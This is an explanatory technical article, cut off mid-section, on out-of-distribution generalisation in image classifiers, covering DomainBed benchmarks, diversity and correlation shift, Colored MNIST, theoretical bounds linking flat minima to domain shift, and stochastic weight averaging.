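# Flat minima, weight averaging and out-of-distribution generalisation: why they help and whether the gains depend on domain structure

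## Testing a model on a domain it was not trained on

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to predict correctly on data that differ systematically from its training data. Researchers mostly study it with image classifiers, because pictures of the same objects are easy to find in several styles. The PACS dataset, for example, contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object, including dogs and horses. Researchers train a classifier on three styles and test it on the fourth. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports that ordinary training gave 97.2% accuracy when photographs were the test style and 79.3% when sketches were.

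One remedy that takes little extra computation is to record the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) many times during a training run and use their average as the final model. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) used this method to raise mean accuracy over five such datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%. The averaging uses no information about how photographs relate to sketches, or even which picture came from which style. Why should it help on a style absent from the training data, and does the gain depend on what the styles have in common?

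### Losses, weights and averages

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. In PACS, for example, sketches are one domain and photographs are another. A model is trained on the source domains and tested on the target domain, which it has not seen.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function scores each prediction, high for a confident mistake and low for a confident correct answer, and training adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training pictures is small. ERM pools the domains, so it treats a misclassified cartoon horse the same way as a misclassified photograph of a horse.

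The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the model's weights. For a model with a single weight, $w$, it is a curve, and the bottom of each dip is a minimum. With two weights, it is a surface with hills and valleys. A ResNet-50, the image network in most of the experiments on this subject, has about 23 million weights, so its landscape can't be drawn, but the idea is the same. Each domain has its own landscape over the same weights, since one network makes different mistakes on photographs and on sketches.

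Near a minimum $w^*$ the one-weight curve looks roughly like a parabola,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w-w^*)^2 .$$

The gradient is the slope, here $h(w-w^*)$. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill, and the gradient is zero at the minimum. The Hessian is the second derivative, here $h$, and it measures how sharply the curve bends. Shifting the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01 if $h=2$, which is a flat minimum, and by 1 if $h=200$, which is a sharp one. For a model with many weights, the gradient is a list with one slope per weight, and the Hessian is a matrix with one entry per pair of weights. A ResNet-50's Hessian has some 500 trillion entries, so researchers usually estimate flatness indirectly. Cha and colleagues, for instance, move the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and record the average rise in the loss.

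An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. If one model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8, the ensemble gives it 0.7, and both models have to run. Weight averaging takes the mean of the models' weights instead, so only one model has to run. The two methods can give different outputs. If a toy model outputs $w^2$ and two copies have weights 1 and 3, the ensemble outputs $(1+9)/2=5$, while the averaged model outputs $2^2=4$. When the weights are closer together, at 1.9 and 2.1, the outputs are 4.01 and 4. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that, in general, this gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the individual weights and their mean.

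### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms meant to improve accuracy on unseen domains, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a public test suite, to compare them under the same conditions. It contains five real datasets and two synthetic ones made from handwritten digits. The table lists the real datasets and the accuracy of ERM on each under two rules for choosing settings.

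| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM, settings chosen on source data | ERM, settings chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| VLCS | four photographic collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1% | 53.0% |
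| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9% | 41.3% |

DomainBed trains a model on all but one of a dataset's domains, tests it on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. The dataset's score is the mean over these tests. For the real datasets, however, the network starts from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Held-out photographs are therefore missing only from the last stage of training, while held-out sketches are more or less new to the network.

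Every training run also needs settings, such as the learning rate, which fixes the size of each step. DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and target, trains a model with each, and keeps one model. Source-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the pictures from every source domain and keeps the model that does best on them. It assumes that what works on the sources will also work on the target. Target-domain validation keeps the model that does best on a sample from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one such check per combination, at the end of training, and do not regard this method as a valid benchmark, because labelled target data is not available in real use. A compromise is to hide each source domain in turn and keep the settings that do best on the hidden sources.

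The choice of validation rule changes the scores considerably. ERM averages 66.6% across all seven datasets with source-domain validation and 68.7% with target-domain validation. Most datasets hardly change, but the score on TerraIncognita rises by 6.9 points. Under source-domain validation, no algorithm in the comparison beat ERM on TerraIncognita by more than 2.5 points, so a paper that switched rules without saying so could report a larger improvement there than any of the algorithms produced.

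Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare ERM with 13 specialised algorithms, most of which use the domain labels to look for something that stays constant across the sources. CORAL, the best of them, pushes the network's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every source domain. It averaged 67.5%, against 66.6% for ERM, and no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their results CORAL leads by 65.0% to 63.2% under the compromise rule. Replacing a small ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved ERM by 3.7 points, more than any specialised algorithm did. One limit of the comparison is that many of the specialised methods turn into ERM when their extra penalty is set near zero, so a search over settings can make a weak method look as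 good as ERM.

DomainBed is still the usual test in 2026. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses its five real datasets, a ResNet-50 and source-domain validation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports using target-domain validation, so its figures are not comparable with the others. ERM is no longer near the top. *High-Rate Mixout* (October 2025) describes ensembles and averages of separately trained models as generally the best performers, but they require training many models (18 in its own comparison). On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 85.5% for Fishr, which matches gradient statistics across the source domains, and 86.4% for SAGM, which seeks flat minima.

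These leads are small, and the averages hide large differences between target domains. In the same PACS results, DynMoE, a network that sends different inputs through different parts of itself, scores 3.0 points above ERM when photographs are the target and 5.4 points below it when sketches are. Pretraining also matters. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) leads on three datasets when the pretrained network is frozen and only the layers on top are trained. When the whole network is trained and photographs are the target, it gets 95.0% and ERM gets 95.1%. The paper's explanation is that PACS photographs are so similar to ImageNet images that there is little left to gain.

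Newer benchmarks have widened the range of tests but have not removed this sensitivity. WILDS collects ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and tissue slides, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that large performance gaps persist there even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. The same paper attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. Outside vision, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) finds that methods are highly sensitive to the evaluation protocol. It also cites earlier work on ERM++, a strengthened baseline, in which the ranking of methods changed with the whole training pipeline. A lead of a point or two on DomainBed is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless both ran with the same network, pretraining and selection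 rule.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A target domain can differ from the sources in two ways. Under diversity shift, new kinds of input appear but the relation between input and label stays the same. A sketch of a horse, for example, still has the label "horse". Under correlation shift, a feature that predicted the label in the sources predicts it differently in the target. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will fail on pictures of cows on a beach. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes such shifts to a hidden variable that influences both the feature and the label.

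Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into two numbers. Let $z$ stand for features that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or background, and let $p$ and $q$ be their distributions in the source and the target. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two domains. Call that set $\mathcal{S}$, and call the set of values that occur in both $\mathcal{T}$. Then

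$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz ,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

Diversity shift adds up the features that one domain has and the other lacks. Correlation shift adds up the changes in what each shared feature implies about the label $y$, and the square root keeps rare features from counting for much. Both lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which of the two domains a labelled picture comes from, and compare the distributions of that network's features. In their study of weight averaging, Ramé and colleagues use simpler definitions: diversity shift is any change in the distribution of inputs, and correlation shift is any change in the distribution of labels given an input.

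By these estimates, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The first version of the DomainBed paper (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) informally made a similar point, that in every dataset in the suite except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. A five-dataset DomainBed average therefore mostly measures accuracy under diversity shift, and a high average does not guarantee that a model will avoid relying on a misleading cue.

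Ye and colleagues also ran ERM and 15 specialised algorithms on both kinds of dataset. No algorithm beat ERM on both. Three ranked above it under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift, and two did the reverse. The scoring is crude. An algorithm earned a point whenever its accuracy rose above ERM's error bar, and on PACS that bar rounded to zero, so CORAL earned a point for 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. The reversal is better evidence that the type of shift matters than that any particular ranking is right.

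### Colored MNIST

The standard test of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced using the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Each image first gets the correct label, 0 or 1, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped to add label noise. Finally, each image is coloured red or green so that the colour agrees with the noisy label 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the target.

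| Model | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Uses colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The noise limits a shape-only model to 75% accuracy in every domain, since a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. It also makes colour the better cue in training, where colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain and 80% in the other. A model that minimises its errors on the sources should therefore follow colour whenever the two cues disagree. It will be right on 85% of the source images, if the two domains are equally large, and on 10% of the target images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a version with one bit for shape and one for colour, and there too the ERM solution is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation between colour and label reverses.

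Colored MNIST is a clean example of correlation shift, the second kind of shift in the formulas above. In one domain, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in another it agrees 10% of the time. Both colours occur equally often in both domains, so $D_{\mathrm{div}}=0$. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8 between the domains, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}=0.8$. Ye and colleagues' estimator gave 0.00 for $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ and 0.67 for $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$, which correctly identifies the type of shift but somewhat understates its size.

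Results on this dataset depend mostly on the selection rule. Held-out pictures from the source domains carry the same colour cue as the training pictures. A model that uses colour therefore scores 85% on them, compared with 75% for one that uses shape, and source-domain validation selects the colour model. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every source domain, scores 10.2% on the reversed target in DomainBed with source-domain validation and 58.5% with target-domain validation. DomainBed's overall Colored MNIST score is harder to interpret because it also includes the two easier cases where the reversed domain is among the sources. ERM's overall score of 51.5%, for example, is the mean of 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%.

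### What "depends on domain structure" can mean

Domain structure means which domains share which predictive relations. In PACS, for example, the outline of a horse's head helps identify the animal in all four domains, while the texture of its coat helps in photographs and some paintings but is missing from most sketches. The claim that a method "depends on domain structure" can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

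Depending on domain structure can mean that a method needs domain labels to run. Fishr (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) needs them because it computes how much the gradients vary from image to image within each source domain and penalises differences between the domains. Weight averaging needs no labels. Reading a method's algorithm is enough to tell whether it needs them, but DomainBed complicates this slightly. Its training code draws a separate batch of images from each source domain, so even ERM uses the labels there, though only to balance the mix of training data.

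Dependence on domain structure can also mean that the size of the gain varies with what the domains share. A method that never uses domain labels may still help a great deal on sketches, very little on photographs, and not at all when a cue's relation to the class reverses in the target domain. To test this, a researcher has to keep the method fixed and vary how the source domains relate to the target, then compare the gains separately, because a single average over many targets would hide the variation.

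Dependence on domain structure can also mean that knowing the structure adds to the gain. Suppose that weight averaging improves accuracy by three points, and adding a penalty based on domain labels raises the improvement to four. The extra point might come from the information in the labels, or from the penalty acting as a general constraint on the weights. A fair test would repeat the training with the domain labels shuffled at random, which keeps the constraint but removes the information about domains.

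## Why a flat minimum might survive a change of domain

Cha and colleagues designed SWAD, their weight-averaging method, to find flat minima because they expected a model at a flat minimum to lose less performance on an unseen domain. Training finds a minimum of the loss on the source domains. The nearest minimum of the loss on the target domain is probably at different weights, so the trained model's target loss depends on how steeply that loss rises between the target minimum and the trained weights.

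A model with one weight shows the size of the effect. Suppose the source loss is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, so that training ends at $\theta=0$, and the target loss has the same shape but its minimum is shifted by 0.5. The trained weight then has a target loss of $\tfrac12 h(0.5)^2$, which is 1.25 in a sharp valley with $h=10$ and 0.05 in a flat valley with $h=0.4$, although the training loss is zero in both.

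With many weights, the added loss is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the displacement and $H$ is the Hessian. It is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, uses this expansion to explain why flat minima improve ordinary test accuracy. It assumes that the training and test losses have roughly the same Hessian because both sets of data come from one distribution, which is no longer the case when the test data come from a new domain.

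The calculation also assumes that the minimum moves equally far in both valleys. Suppose instead that the new domain gives both valleys the same slope, say 1, at the trained weight. The slope is $h$ times the distance to the minimum, so the minimum is now 0.1 away in the sharp valley and 2.5 away in the flat one, and the ranking reverses.

| Valley | Target loss if the minimum moves by 0.5 | Target loss if the slope at the trained weight becomes 1 |
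|---|---|---|
| Sharp, $h=10$ | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Flat, $h=0.4$ | 0.05 | 1.25 |

It is not obvious which column is closer to a real change of domain. The training data constrain the weight only weakly in a flat valley, so new data could easily move the minimum far. The case for flat minima therefore needs evidence about both how far minima move in real networks and how curved they are.

### Robust loss and two theorems

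To turn the intuition into a theorem, Cha and colleagues replace the source loss $\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta)$ with a robust loss, the worst source loss within a radius $\gamma$ of the current weights:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta+\Delta).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model by minimising an approximation of the robust loss. At the bottom of the one-weight valley, the robust loss is $\tfrac12 h\gamma^2$, so with $\gamma=0.5$ it equals the loss from a displacement of 0.5.

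The radius $\gamma$ determines which valley has the lower robust loss. Suppose the sharp valley reaches a minimum loss of 0 and the flat one reaches 0.1, so ordinary training favours the sharp valley. With $\gamma=0.5$, the robust losses are 1.25 for the sharp valley and 0.15 for the flat one, so the flat valley is better. With $\gamma=0.1$, they are 0.05 and 0.102, so the sharp valley is better. The robust losses are equal at a radius of about 0.14.

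Theorem 1 of Cha and colleagues puts a ceiling on the target loss $\mathcal E_T(\theta)$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $I$ source domains and $m$ training examples in total, the following holds for all weights $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)<\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}} .$$

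The robust source loss is the only term that depends on the weights. It is low when the weights fit the training images and the surrounding region is flat.

The divergence term measures how different the pictures in the target are from those in the sources. For each source $D_i$, $\mathrm{Div}$ is twice the largest difference between the probability of a set of pictures under $D_i$ and its probability under the target $T$, over all possible sets. It runs from 0 for identical domains to 2 for domains with no pictures in common.

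The confidence term accounts for the training pictures being only a finite sample. Cha and colleagues cover the weight space with $N=\lceil(\mathrm{diam}/\gamma)^d\rceil$ small balls, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{diam}$ is the diameter of the space. The VC dimension $v_k$ is the largest number of examples that the models in ball $k$ can label in every possible way, which measures how flexible those models are.

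In the proof, moving from the sources to the target can raise the expected loss by at most the divergence term. Cha and colleagues bound the expected source loss from the sample by applying a standard sampling bound to the worst weights in each ball. Any $\theta$ lies in some ball of diameter $\gamma$, so that ball's worst weights are within $\gamma$ of $\theta$, and the robust loss at $\theta$ is at least as high as their loss on the sample.

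Theorem 2 concerns $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$, the weights that minimise the robust loss, and compares them with the best possible weights for the target:

$$\mathcal E_T(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta}\mathcal E_T(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta)+\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+C .$$

The difference between the two source losses is the increase in loss from requiring flatness. In the example with two valleys and $\gamma=0.5$, it is $0.15-0=0.15$. It is small whenever some flat region fits the training data nearly as well as the best sharp minimum. The coefficient on the divergence is twice that in Theorem 1 because the proof compares losses across domains twice, once for the chosen weights and once for the best target weights. $C$ combines two confidence terms, one for the small balls and one for the whole weight space.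 The theorem covers exact minimisers of the robust loss, which SWAD does not compute.

### Weaknesses of the bound

Cha and colleagues conjecture that flatness matters more under a change of domain than in ordinary testing. Their Theorem 1 does not support this, because it adds flatness and divergence as separate terms. If a flatter solution lowers the robust loss from 0.3 to 0.1, the upper bound on target loss falls by 0.2 whether the target is a set of sketches or more pictures from the sources. The one-weight calculation does support the conjecture, because the flat minimum's advantage grows with the square of the distance the valley moves, from 1.2 at a distance of 0.5 to 4.8 at a distance of 1.

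For large shifts, the divergence term alone is close to the maximum possible loss. In PACS, for example, the set of all pictures made of thin black lines on a white background contains most of the sketches and almost none of the photographs, paintings or cartoons. $\mathrm{Div}$ is therefore close to 2 for every source, and the divergence term is close to 1. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about sketches, however flat the minimum is.

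The confidence term is far larger still. The number of balls is exponential in the number of weights $d$, so $\ln N$ is about $d\ln(\mathrm{diam}/\gamma)$. For a ResNet-50 trained on the roughly 10,000 PACS images, the term is about 40 even if $\gamma$ is half the diameter of the weight space, or 28 in the slightly tighter form in the proof. It grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero.

At a fixed $\gamma$, the divergence and confidence terms in the theorem's bound are the same for every choice of weights, so the bound ranks weights by their robust loss. This ranking doesn't require the bound's actual value. It is a reasonable motivation for an algorithm but a weak explanation, because a model with a lower bound than another can still have a higher loss.

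The theorem also assumes that one labelling function gives the correct label in every domain, which excludes correlation shift. Without this assumption the bound can fail, as it does on Colored MNIST. A model that uses only colour has a source error of 15% there, and if it is perfectly flat, its robust loss is also 15%. Colour and digit shape agree in 70% of images in one source, 65% in the other and 30% in the target, so the divergence term is 0.375. With unlimited data the confidence term vanishes, and the formula would cap the target error at 52.5%, but the true error is 90%. Cha and colleagues note that a term for disagreement between labelling functions can be added, but flatness would not reduce that term either.

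*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses the same bound to explain why training on altered images helps under distribution shift. Its argument that augmentation leads to flatter minima is separate from the bound, but the last step, from flatness to accuracy on new data, has the same gaps.

### A new domain can change the curvature

The argument so far assumes that the target valley has the same shape as the source valley. If the curvature at the same weights is 0.4 on the sources but 10 on the target, a displacement of 0.5 raises the target loss by 1.25, even though the minimum was flat in training.

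This happens even in a linear model. Let the prediction be $\theta x$, where $x$ is the strength of some feature, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The curvature $h$ is the mean of $x^2$. Suppose $x$ measures how strongly outlines stand out, with a mean square of 0.4 in photographs and 10 in sketches, and the same value of $\theta$ is correct for both, so the minimum does not move. If limited training data leave $\theta$ off by 0.5, the loss is 0.05 on photographs and 1.25 on sketches. In the extreme case, the feature is missing from the sources, and the source loss is perfectly flat in $\theta$ because the training data contain no information about its correct value.

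For deep image networks, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the curvature of the last layer. It covers networks that average their features over the whole picture and then apply a linear classifier. For one picture, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries, a common measure of sharpness) is

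$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the averaged feature vector and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Both depend on the picture. With two classes, the sum is 0.02 when the network is 99% confident and 0.48 when it is 60% confident. A network that is sure about photographs and unsure about sketches can therefore be 24 times sharper on sketches with exactly the same weights and equally large features.

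The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a network that misclassifies a digit with 99% confidence because of its colour is as flat on that image as one that classifies it correctly with the same confidence, if their features are equally large. At least in the last layer, low curvature on the target does not show that a model has avoided a misleading cue. Fishr is designed to make the curvature similar across the source domains, which may make a mismatch with the target less likely but cannot rule it out.

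### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised an objection that applies even without a change of domain. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ changes the Hessian but leaves every prediction the same.

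Two sets of weights can compute the same function, and so have the same accuracy on every domain, yet differ greatly in sharpness. For example, a network with one hidden unit might have output $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ and a single training example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. Under the loss $\tfrac12(\text{output}-y)^2$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both fit the example perfectly and give identical predictions for every input. The trace of the Hessian is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The robust loss with $\gamma=0.5$ is 0.35 for the first pair and about 12.5 for the second.

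Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low. They show that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot be used to tell these minima apart.

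The objection rules out flatness as a general explanation of accuracy, because a sharp minimum can be a rescaled copy of a flat one. It matters less when comparing networks that start from the same pretrained weights and train in similar ways, since there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to rescale one network's layers by a factor of ten and leave another's alone. Comparisons between training methods are less reliable, because a method could change the scale of the layers as a side effect.

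A measure that ignores scale answers the objection more directly. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply the curvature of a layer by the size of its weights. For a layer with weight rows $w_s$ the measure is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives for rows $s$ and $s'$. In the small network, $\kappa$ for the output weight is $w_2^2w_1^2$, which equals 1 for both copies. In larger networks, complete invariance to rescaling individual units also requires a normalisation of the features first.

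Relative flatness has a clearer connection to new data than raw curvature does. If a layer multiplies its input features $\phi$ by weights $w$, then $w(\phi+A\phi)=(w+wA)\phi$ for any matrix $A$, so distorting the features slightly has exactly the same effect as changing the weights slightly. Petzka and colleagues use this identity to show that, at a minimum, random distortions of relative size $\delta$ raise the loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/2q$ on average, where $q$ is the number of features. A model that is flat in this sense should tolerate a new domain that slightly weakens or mixes the features it relies on. The argument does not extend to domains that change the features a great deal.

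The result holds if small neighbourhoods around the training examples represent the test data and the correct label stays the same within each neighbourhood. Petzka and colleagues tested the condition on labels with artificial data from two classes, drawing 100 datasets of 500 points at each level of separation between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap (the difference between test loss and training loss) grew with the separation and vanished when nearby points often had different labels. On 110 small networks trained on ordinary photographs, relative flatness tracked the gap better than the usual Hessian trace did. In each of these tests, the training and test data came from the same distribution. A new domain by definition makes the condition on neighbourhoods harder to meet, and correlation shift can violate the condition on labels too.

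*Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) proves a similar result for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A flat minimum keeps the loss low over the set of altered data distributions that correspond to small changes in the weights. There is no guarantee that sketches are among them.

### A bound that links flatness to the size of the shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, deal with one weakness of the earlier theorem, the lack of any interaction between flatness and the shift. They divide the space of all examples into $K$ cells such that the loss varies by at most $\epsilon$ within a cell. For a loss no greater than $M$ and samples of $n$ examples from each domain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

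$$\mathcal L_T\le\hat{\mathcal L}_S+M\,d(S,T)+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $d(S,T)$ adds up, over the cells, the differences between the source's and the target's share of examples. A shift that moves pictures around inside their cells adds nothing to $d$. Zou and colleagues then prove that $\epsilon$ has a ceiling that falls with sharpness, measured as the squared size of the weights times the trace of the Hessian. A flatter model can therefore have larger cells for the same $\epsilon$, and with larger cells more of the shift costs nothing.

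The sampling term now depends on the number of cells, $K$, instead of the number of weights, which is a real improvement. But with 10,000 training images, $K$ has to be below about 800 for that term to be less than the maximum loss, and it is hard to divide all photographs, paintings and sketches into 800 groups with nearly equal loss inside each. The cells divide up picture-label pairs, so a reversed cue counts as a move between cells and raises $d$. The link between sharpness and $\epsilon$ is proved only for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The theorem therefore makes the intuition precise for small shifts in simple models, but mostly doesn't explain the jump from photographs to sketches.

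### Flat minima that generalise badly

Recent theoretical work has also examined whether flatness helps when training and test data come from the same distribution, which should be the easier case. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) studies smooth convex losses, which have no separate valleys. It constructs a problem in which, with probability at least one half, the training loss has both a perfectly flat minimum with a large test loss and a sharp minimum with the lowest possible test loss.

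The construction uses examples with a huge number of features, each either 0 or 1 at random. With so many features, there is probably at least one that is 0 in every training example. Changing the weight on that feature does not affect the training loss, so the loss is flat in that direction. But the feature is 1 in half of new examples, and a wrong weight raises the loss on them. The same paper proves that methods built to seek flat minima, including SAM, can end at solutions with a high test loss in problems where ordinary gradient descent does well.

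Schliserman and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a worst case, that the same problem also has flat minima that generalise well, and that the number of features has to be exponential in the number of examples, or over a million features for 20 examples. A change of domain could produce the same failure with far fewer features. If a feature is absent from all the source domains but common in the target, the training loss is flat with respect to its weight, yet that weight affects predictions in the target, as in the linear model of outlines.

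Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, reach a more favourable result by asking how flat a bad solution can become. In the small ReLU network, rescaling can make the trace $w_1^2+w_2^2$ arbitrarily large but never smaller than 2. Vardhan and colleagues find a similar lower bound for two-layer networks that fit their training data perfectly, when the inputs are normally distributed and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. If the first layer points in the wrong directions, no rescaling brings the trace near the minimum. With ReLUs, it stays larger than the minimum by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, or about 100 for 10,000 examples. For a narrower class of labels, and with little label noise, they also prove that every solution close to the minimum trace generalises well.

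The two results are compatible. Vardhan and colleagues point out that the counterexample needs features that take only the values 0 and 1, so that one of them can be 0 throughout the training set. Normally distributed inputs vary in every direction in the training data, so a wrong weight raises the training loss. Flatness appears to be informative when all the features that matter in testing vary in the training data. This condition depends on what the source and target domains share, so we cannot check it from the source loss landscape alone. The favourable theorem also covers only the flattest solutions, so it does not imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks is better.

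Experiments with ordinary test data are another reason for caution about such comparisons. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, find that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often lead to sharper minima, which can coincide with better accuracy and robustness. They argue that some functions, such as those with tight boundaries between classes, are inherently sharper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that flat minima beat most sharp ones within a given landscape, but a few sharp minima beat even the flattest. Gradient descent rarely finds those few until more training data reshapes the landscape and makes them relatively wide.

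The direction of the flatness matters as well as the amount. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along one weight and 0.4 along another, moving 0.5 away from the minimum raises the loss by 1.25 along the steep direction and 0.05 along the flat one. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a bound on the generalisation gap. Information-theoretic bounds limit the gap by how much information the final weights contain about the particular training sample. In the new bound, variation between training runs adds little to the limit if it lies along flat directions.

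Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks on small photographs at each of several settings. As the batch size fell, the true gap and the new bound both shrank, while an earlier bound grew. The new bound was also much closer to the true gap. However, it applies only when training and test data share a distribution, and most of its value comes from a term that uses the gradient of the expected loss, which they had to estimate from held-out data. For an unseen domain, that estimate would require pictures from the target domain.

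## Averaging weights along one training run

SWAD adapts stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced SWA in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

SWA starts from a network that has completed most or all of its training. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate towards zero so that the weights settle. SWA instead keeps the rate fairly high, or makes it cyclical, so that it falls for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then jumps back up. With a constant rate, SWA takes a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights $w$, after each epoch. With a cyclical rate, it takes one at the low point of each cycle. It then updates a running average,

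$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}}\leftarrow\frac{n\,w_{\mathrm{SWA}}+w}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of checkpoints already in the average. The only extra memory needed is for a second copy of the weights. Many networks also have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using means and variances recorded during training. Those records do not fit the averaged weights, so SWA makes one more pass over the training data to recompute them.

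Averaged weights can perform much better than any of the checkpoints they come from. Izmailov and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a constant learning rate for 300 epochs. The checkpoints stayed at about 65% test accuracy, but averaging the weights of those from epoch 140 onwards gave a network that reached 81.7%. The gain over a fully trained network is smaller. A 164-layer ResNet scored 78.5% with ordinary training and 79.8% with SWA in the same number of epochs.

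### Why the average lands nearer the centre

Each training step uses a small random batch of images, so the gradient is noisy. At a constant learning rate, the noise keeps pushing the weights away from the minimum while the slope pulls them back. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the weights follow a normal distribution centred on the minimum.

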